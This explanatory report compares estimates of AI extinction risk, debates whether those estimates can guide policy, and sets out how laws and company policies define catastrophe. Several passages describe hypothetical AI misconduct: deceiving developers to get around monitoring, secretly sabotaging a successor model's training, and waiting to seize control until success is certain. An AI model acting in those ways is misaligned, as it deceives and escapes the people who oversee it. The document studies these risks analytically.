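| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 15% | 30% |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

Published estimates differ in the outcomes they cover, their conditions and their deadlines. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has given a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover (both are in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*). The first figure depends on such AI being built, covers only the ten years afterwards, and isn't an estimate of extinction, since the death of "most humans" could leave billions alive. Ord's 10% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI over about a century, and he allowed for a substantial chance that advanced AI would arrive later than that.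 Musk has used his 10–20% for several different disasters. *existential risk from ai survey results*, by the compiler of a database of such figures, compares them while acknowledging that "most estimates aren't directly comparable".

### One survey, three wordings

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent a survey invitation to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with a working email address. The researchers offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to accept.

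Each respondent who reached the extinction questions saw one of three versions, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
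| As in the first row, but within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, but it should be no higher. The second question covers only extinction caused by losing control of AI, while the first covers any way that AI advances could cause extinction, including misuse. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2022 survey produced the same medians of 5% and 10%. The second wording probably made the outcome seem more likely by giving people a specific story to imagine.

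All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, which is fairly close to the academic meaning of existential risk. But nobody can calculate expected deaths from the answers, because a respondent who was sure that AI would never kill anyone could still have answered 50%.

Nearly all respondents also got a fourth question. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", which can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the last category was 5% again, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that this AI will exist should raise the estimate. The most likely reason it didn't is that the format made people assign some of the 100% to good outcomes before they settled on a number for the worst one.

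Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because some of the questions assumed that such an AI would be built. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to those questions could support alarming conclusions (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). His complaint is fair for the fourth question, but the three direct questions did not assume this, and their mean answers were higher.

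### How the median can be 5% and the mean 16%

Imagine that ten researchers give these answers, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30, 90

The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5%. The ten answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. More than half the total comes from the respondent who said 90%. If that person had said 50% instead, the mean would have been 12% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

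The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean, 16%, is the probability someone should act on if they think each of the ten is equally likely to be right. But few people would trust all ten equally, and Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. It is better to report the spread as well. In the real survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, depending on the wording, so a journalist could truthfully report either that the typical researcher said 5% or that nearly half said 10% or more.

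The low response rate is a weakness. Grace and colleagues checked whether worried people were more likely to answer and found no large effect, but they had limited information about people who didn't reply. They also say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. In another part of the survey, the forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although the two should mean nearly the same thing.

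### The 2022 forecasting tournament

To get more careful answers, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament with 169 people. It lasted from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Some participants were experts on particular risks. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

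The Institute defined its outcomes precisely. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. These are death-count definitions, so although the Institute called the event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a future in which everyone lives under the permanent control of machines would count as neither. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

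| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The ratio of catastrophe to extinction by 2100 is 2.13 / 0.38, or about 5.6, for the superforecasters, and 12 / 3 = 4 for the AI experts. Nearly any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would also count as a catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians therefore imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' medians imply 25%. (This is approximate, because the person with the median forecast for one outcome may not be the person with the median forecast for the other.)

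So the two groups roughly agreed about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone, but disagreed much more about whether one would happen. Both thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Some forecasters, like RAND's researchers, cited the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

The share is still high compared with other dangers. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 54. For engineered pathogens, which the Institute asked about in a separate, later survey, the ratio was 80. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

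After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Part of the rise may have come from a change in wording, since the later question covered extinction from any cause.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. According to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.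 There were only about 30 AI experts, so a few worried recruits could have moved their median a good deal.

### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The clearest result in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

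On all the checked questions together, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Most importantly, the people who did well on short-range questions were about as worried about the long run as the people who did badly, so the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction.

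The superforecasters' mistake about how fast AI would progress also explains only part of the gap. When they assumed that general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%, still well below the 6% that experts gave on the same assumption. The rest of the disagreement must be about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it, which a mathematics competition doesn't test.

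More results will come in 2030. One of the tournament's questions is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The same question, put to other groups

Researchers have since used the first AI Impacts wording with other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which the organisers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience a close variant of the question. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. The organisers had also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which presumably meant that respondents should assume nobody would intervene. If so, it removed one of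 the main reasons for a low answer.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers to estimate the risk. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the models' answers are far from independent. Developers train them on much the same human writing, including earlier surveys and famous people's estimates.

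A smaller survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who favour high estimates will say that learning the arguments makes people worry, while sceptics can reply that people who already worry are the ones who read the arguments. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

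### Where the 3% comes from

In April 2026 the journal *Nature* reported that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The figure comes from a survey by a team at University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey in full. The team emailed nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey ran in June and July 2024, almost two years before *Nature*'s report.

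One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account for a wider audience, calls this result a corrective to media hype.

| Worry | Share of answers |
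|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% figure is not as low as it sounds, because no worry reached 11%. Bias, a mainstream concern, got 4.5%. The categories also split up related fears. An answer about humans losing control of AI might have been counted under alignment, existential risk or disempowerment. These three add up to 8.4%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted under more than one of them.

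Even the plain 3% is consistent with the 5% from AI Impacts, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. All 4,260 researchers could have believed that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and still named something else as their greatest worry, such as false information that is already spreading, because people often worry most about the most likely or most immediate danger.

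In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In the same survey, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%.

The 3% is evidence against the stronger claim that most AI researchers see extinction as the central problem of their field. A 5% chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths, so anyone who believed that number and ranked dangers by expected deaths would name extinction. Most researchers evidently don't think that way. They may put the chance much lower than 5%, or people who write "5%" on a form may mean only that they can't rule extinction out.

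O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. They say it treats respondents as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The first point is good, but the second is less fair to Grace and colleagues, who published the whole spread of answers and stressed the disagreement. An open question also has a drawback, since it makes people choose a single worry and leaves any others unrecorded.

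### Can governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these probabilities. They say a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, which forecasters call a reference class. Insurers can price a young driver's policy because thousands of young drivers have had accidents. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparisons with animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution are no help in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

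Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from an accepted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. No such theory exists for how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave.

That leaves the forecaster's track record. Forecasters lack similar events to practise on, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would say 1% for a one-in-a-million event, which is ten thousand times too high. Showing reliably that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and a trillion under another.

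Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, had tried to supply the missing reference classes. He looked at how many large animals died out after humans arrived, how often feared inventions turned out to be deadly, and how often products have serious defects, among other things. Depending on how he combined them, his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He takes this as a reason for concern that doesn't rest on speculation. But the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

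Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers may be less affected by the wording, but nobody has shown by how much.

The usual reply is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to name one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth, say from 1% to 0.9%. If each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $1 million, the rule is worth its cost whenever the original chance is above 1 in 8,200. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

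Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should prefer measures that are worth having whether the risk is large or negligible. This works well for cheap measures such as better computer security, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive ones. They also think that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify it with evidence that others can accept. That is a respectable political principle about who must prove their case, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is. They do take a position on the danger, saying that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions make it worse.

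Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) goes further, accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief and anyone can have one about a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that, but they argue that these particular beliefs have too little basis to justify imposing burdens on other people.

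The numbers may matter less than either side assumes. A doctoral student whom Marcus quoted suggests starting from the decision and asking how high p(doom) would have to be to change it. In the example above, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both well above the threshold, so a government would not need to know which group was right. Despite their different estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. A ban on superintelligence would cost far more, so the difference between 0.38% and 3% could change the decision, which makes the unreliability of the estimates a serious problem.

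Hinton's 10–20% is among the most quoted figures, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. In September 2026 he said on the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate and that it would be silly to say 1%, but also that nobody knew how to make such an estimate (凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026)). These remarks are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how to estimate a probability has little basis for ruling out 1%.

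Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that month that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied in an October interview with The Guardian, which 凤凰网 reported. He said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that the danger was serious. He said nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of overturning. Most people would also refuse at 1%, so his argument for caution doesn't depend on the figure Huang was attacking.

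## Laws and company policies that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

A government that orders companies to report or reduce catastrophic risks has to define those risks precisely enough for the companies to know which ones the order covers. People arguing about Hinton's 10% can do so without agreeing on what it measures. California and New York define catastrophic risk by a number of victims and a sum of money, both tiny by the standards of the debate about extinction.

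### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The statutory text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or losses.

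California's law defines catastrophic risk by its cause as well as by deaths and dollars. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law covers models that help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commit a cyberattack or serious crime without "meaningful human oversight", or that evade their developer's control. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that the help with weapons must be expert-level. The law excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

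This is roughly Schmidt's definition of existential risk with a threshold and a list of causes added. The additions remove the definition's oddest result, that a year of road accidents would count as an existential risk.

An earlier draft of the bill required more than 100 victims, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 victims but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". It therefore excludes four linked attacks with 30 victims each, which the draft could have covered.

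New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 targeted "critical harm", defined as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage (Transparency Coalition, *Guide to the RAISE Act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That version uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

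Few companies have to comply. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight. Each must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases (eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). New York requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

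The threshold for reporting an incident is lower than the threshold for a catastrophe, so New York will receive reports of some near misses. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists two such incidents: a loss of control that causes a single death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

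Congress may override both laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also make large developers deal with "catastrophic" risks themselves (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft in September would both override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI*).

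### Laws without a death count

The European Union's AI Act targets "systemic risk" and sets no threshold for deaths. One developer's framework, hosted by METR (2025), describes systemic risks in terms close to the Act's, as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Under this wording, a harm can qualify even if it involves no deaths or property damage. Under its best-known numerical threshold, the Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it.

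Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI wrote a framework partly to meet this code. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections. California's list of causes doesn't include manipulation.

A US federal law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", as quoted by Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*. It separately defines global catastrophic risk, which covers events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization on a global scale. Congress used "existential" more narrowly than philosophers do. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would not count as existential under the Act, though it could well count as a global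 catastrophe.

The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment (U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*). The assessment covers threats from supervolcanoes to emerging technologies, according to PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026). The Act imposes no duty on AI companies. Congress could use a definition this sweeping because nobody will have to prove in court that an event met it.

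### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with the laws. It gives California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion as an example of severe harm, but refers only to "fatalities", not serious injuries. It also says that OpenAI's older policy may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

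OpenAI's duties under this policy depend on what a model can do rather than on how many people have died. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could create a new kind of threat, such as by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

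Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 because it might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the policy, whose rules can apply even if no one has died. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

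Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in April, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", without specifying a number of deaths. In a footnote, Anthropic says that this is the plain meaning of the term and that it addresses the thresholds in SB 53 in a separate document. The company has revised the policy several times since.

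One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model used inside an AI company might secretly change how its successor is trained. The threshold is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, because the damage happens when humanity's prospects get worse, even if the deaths come much later or not at all.

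| Rule | Harm counted | Number | Causes covered | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Death or serious injury; property loss | Over 50 people or over $1 billion, in one incident | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes; evading control | Publish a safety plan; report incidents |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | No death count | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; manipulation | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents |
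| US Act of 2022, existential risk | Human extinction | Everyone | Any | Government assessment |
| US Act of 2022, global catastrophic risk | Serious worldwide harm to civilization | None | Any | Government assessment |
| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury; economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, or during development for the most dangerous abilities |
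| Anthropic *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) | Existential threats; destabilized global systems | None | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Publish risk reports; maintain safeguards |

The laws and policies whose definitions come closest to extinction impose the weakest obligations. The 2022 Act requires officials to study the problem. Anthropic makes ambitious recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it fears that careless competitors would overtake a company that stopped alone. The state laws, which define catastrophe by measurable harms such as deaths and financial losses, can compel a company to act.

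### Why the legal numbers are so low

Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as California's threshold requires:

8.2 billion / 50 = 164 million

Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, roughly 160 million times California's threshold of 50 deaths. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" of deaths is less than 100 times California's. A disaster with 10,000 deaths, 200 times California's threshold, would still be too small for Bostrom and Cirkovic to count as a global catastrophe.

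A low threshold has practical advantages, the most obvious being that the harm is easier to prove. A court can establish that 51 people died and whether a model helped to kill them, but not that humanity has lost its potential. No court would exist after an extinction, so a law meant to prevent extinction has to apply to something that happens earlier, such as a smaller disaster, a dangerous ability or a failure to take precautions.

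Smaller disasters are also easier to insure. Insurers need to estimate how often a loss will occur and be able to pay for it. A group of them could cover a $1 billion accident, but nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction. This is more a general reason to prefer countable losses than an explanation of SB 53, which doesn't require developers to buy insurance.

Small disasters also give early warning. Suppose, for illustration, that AI disasters ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. For every one that killed more than 50,000 people, there would be about 1,000 that killed more than 50. A regulator who heard only about the largest would have almost nothing to learn from until it was too late. Reports of the smaller ones would let regulators learn by trial and error, which Bostrom considers impossible for existential catastrophes.

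### An attack that kills 60 people

Suppose that in 2027 a man with basic scientific training uses an AI model to make poison gas. He releases it in a railway station and kills 60 people. The model's developer is large enough that all of these rules apply to it.

This attack is probably a catastrophe under the California and New York laws, because more than 50 people died in one incident and the model helped to make a chemical weapon. The developer would have to report it. But if the attacker could have found the same instructions on a public website, the exclusion for public information might apply. The death toll also matters. If he had killed 45 people and seriously injured nobody, the attack would fall outside the definition, although the model would have been just as dangerous. If he had also seriously injured six people, the attack would fall within it, because the laws count deaths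 and serious injuries together.

Suppose he instead uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and 60 patients die. If he directed the model throughout, the deaths would probably not count, because the cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. This gap is strange because one of Schmidt's main fears in London was "evil people" using AI to break into computers.

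In the EU, one death is enough to make an event a "serious incident", which the developer would have to report. Officials would have to judge separately whether harm on this scale was large enough for the model to pose a systemic risk. Under the 2022 Act, the attack would be neither an existential nor a global catastrophe, though it might influence the government's next assessment.

Sixty deaths are also far short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's policy and the global destabilization in Anthropic's. But both policies cover models that can significantly help people with basic training make chemical weapons. The attack would suggest that the developer had underestimated the model or that its safeguards had failed, and either would be a reason to fix the problem before someone killed thousands. The companies' capability thresholds serve this purpose better than a death count because they would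 have applied before anyone died.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply, though, because testing what a model can do is more difficult than counting deaths. In both policies, the company also does most of the judging itself. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would partly fix this. The law would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and their developers would answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the test results.

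### What the thresholds miss

The low number means that "catastrophic" covers disasters of a fairly ordinary size. Road accidents in the United States kill more than 50 people in about half a day. A legal definition doesn't have to match ordinary speech, and the list of causes excludes most ordinary disasters, but the mismatch can still mislead people. A model could pose very little catastrophic risk under Anthropic's definition and a good deal under California's, so anyone who reads that a company considers its catastrophic risk low needs to know which definition the company used.

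Under a dollar threshold, an event that kills nobody can count as a catastrophe. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If an AI system had done this by itself, the theft would probably have met California's definition. California's dollar threshold is also lower relative to its victim threshold than OpenAI's is. It works out to $20 million per victim, compared with $100 million for OpenAI if its thresholds are read as $200 billion and 2,000 people.

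The objection is weaker than it looks because the law specifies a cause as well as a sum. An AI system that stole $1.5 billion without human oversight would be alarming even if every customer got their money back, because it would have shown it could acquire resources on its own. That is one of the abilities an AI would need to stay out of human control.

More seriously, the single-incident test misses slow and permanent losses. If criminals used a model in 1,000 unconnected attacks that killed 40 people each, 40,000 people would die, but none of the attacks would legally count as a catastrophe. The test would also miss gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any deaths, destroyed buildings or identifiable date. SB 53 lists evading human control as a cause of catastrophe, but this counts only if it could lead to the required casualties or property loss.

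Other rules come closer to covering permanent harm. The EU's references to fundamental rights and society could cover a gradual loss of self-government, and Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers irreversible damage that nobody notices at the time. OpenAI says it tracks harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", but a harm must still reach its thresholds for deaths or dollars. None of these is easy to enforce. A judge applying a law against permanent disempowerment would have to decide that people could never regain control, while people still had enough control to enforce the judgment.

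### Do rules against small disasters prevent large ones?

A law meant to prevent incidents that kill 50 people may also reduce the risk of one that kills billions. If laboratories that make DNA to order check their customers, it becomes harder to build a pathogen, whether it would kill 60 people or 60 million. Better security makes a model harder to steal, whatever the thief plans to do with it. A developer can take these precautions without knowing how bad the worst case is.

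This works only if the law leads companies to take precautions. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their plans and report what goes wrong, and Americans for Responsible Innovation calls "mere transparency" insufficient in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Publication lets outsiders criticize a bad plan and makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a public promise, but the safeguards a company accurately describes may still be weak.

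Even good precautions against small disasters would do little to prevent large ones that happen in a different way. Each step towards gradual disempowerment, for example, could comply with every rule in the table.

There may also be no small disasters to warn of a large one. A terrorist with a weak pathogen may strike before anyone has a strong one, and regulators can learn from the attack. But an AI system that aimed to take control, and could predict that people would shut it down if it failed, would have reason to cause no trouble until it could succeed. The number of incidents could then stay at zero while the danger grew. Bensinger and colleagues argue that training can't distinguish an honest AI from one that is waiting for an opportunity. Their argument makes this scenario a real possibility, though the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that less careful systems will give some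 warning.

A single threshold can also lead companies to focus on smaller catastrophes at the expense of larger ones. Suppose a company can fund only one of two projects. One would prevent ten attacks that would kill 60 people each, saving 600 lives. The other would reduce the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, saving 82,000 lives on average. SB 53 puts the risk of extinction in the same category as a risk of 51 deaths. The first project would spare the company ten catastrophes that it would have to report and answer for in public, while the second would probably make no visible difference.

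## The September 2026 warnings from Anthropic researchers

In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a public argument began over whether AI would kill everyone. That harm would be far larger than the 51 deaths that can count as a catastrophe under California's law.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers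 choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

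According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Hubinger also said that today's models are low risk and that the danger comes from AI that improves itself. This is compatible with his 10% figure, which is mostly about systems nobody has built yet, but someone who saw only his first reply could easily have thought he was describing the Claude they already used. In October, METR also judged that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

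Axios thinks it would be reckless not to take Anthropic's researchers seriously, because they work with models the public hasn't seen, but it also calls their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Working with an unreleased model helps someone judge what AI will be able to do next year, but it helps much less in judging whether a superintelligence in 2035 would kill people. The researchers' agreement with each other is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded one. Anthropic has therefore probably attracted people who were already worried.

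### Extinction, loss of control and a hijacked internet

Within days, journalists were presenting several better-known people as agreeing with Coxon, although those people had warned about different things and one of the quotations was a year old.

| Speaker | Harm named | Chance given | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 8 September | AI "could kill us all" | None | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, 8 September | Death of all humans | Over 10% | Next ten years |
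| Hinton, 9 September | Human extinction | About 10% | Same as Hubinger's |
| Christiano, 9 September | "Irreversible loss of control" | 4%, rising to 15% | One year; three years |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None given |
| Amodei, 12 September | AI agents able to take over the internet | None | 6 to 12 months |

Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

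Paul Christiano warned mainly that people could lose control of AI. He had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the committee that oversees safety across the company. He explains how he thinks this loss of control could happen in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). Companies may fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Every improvement would then give them more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. Within six months, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

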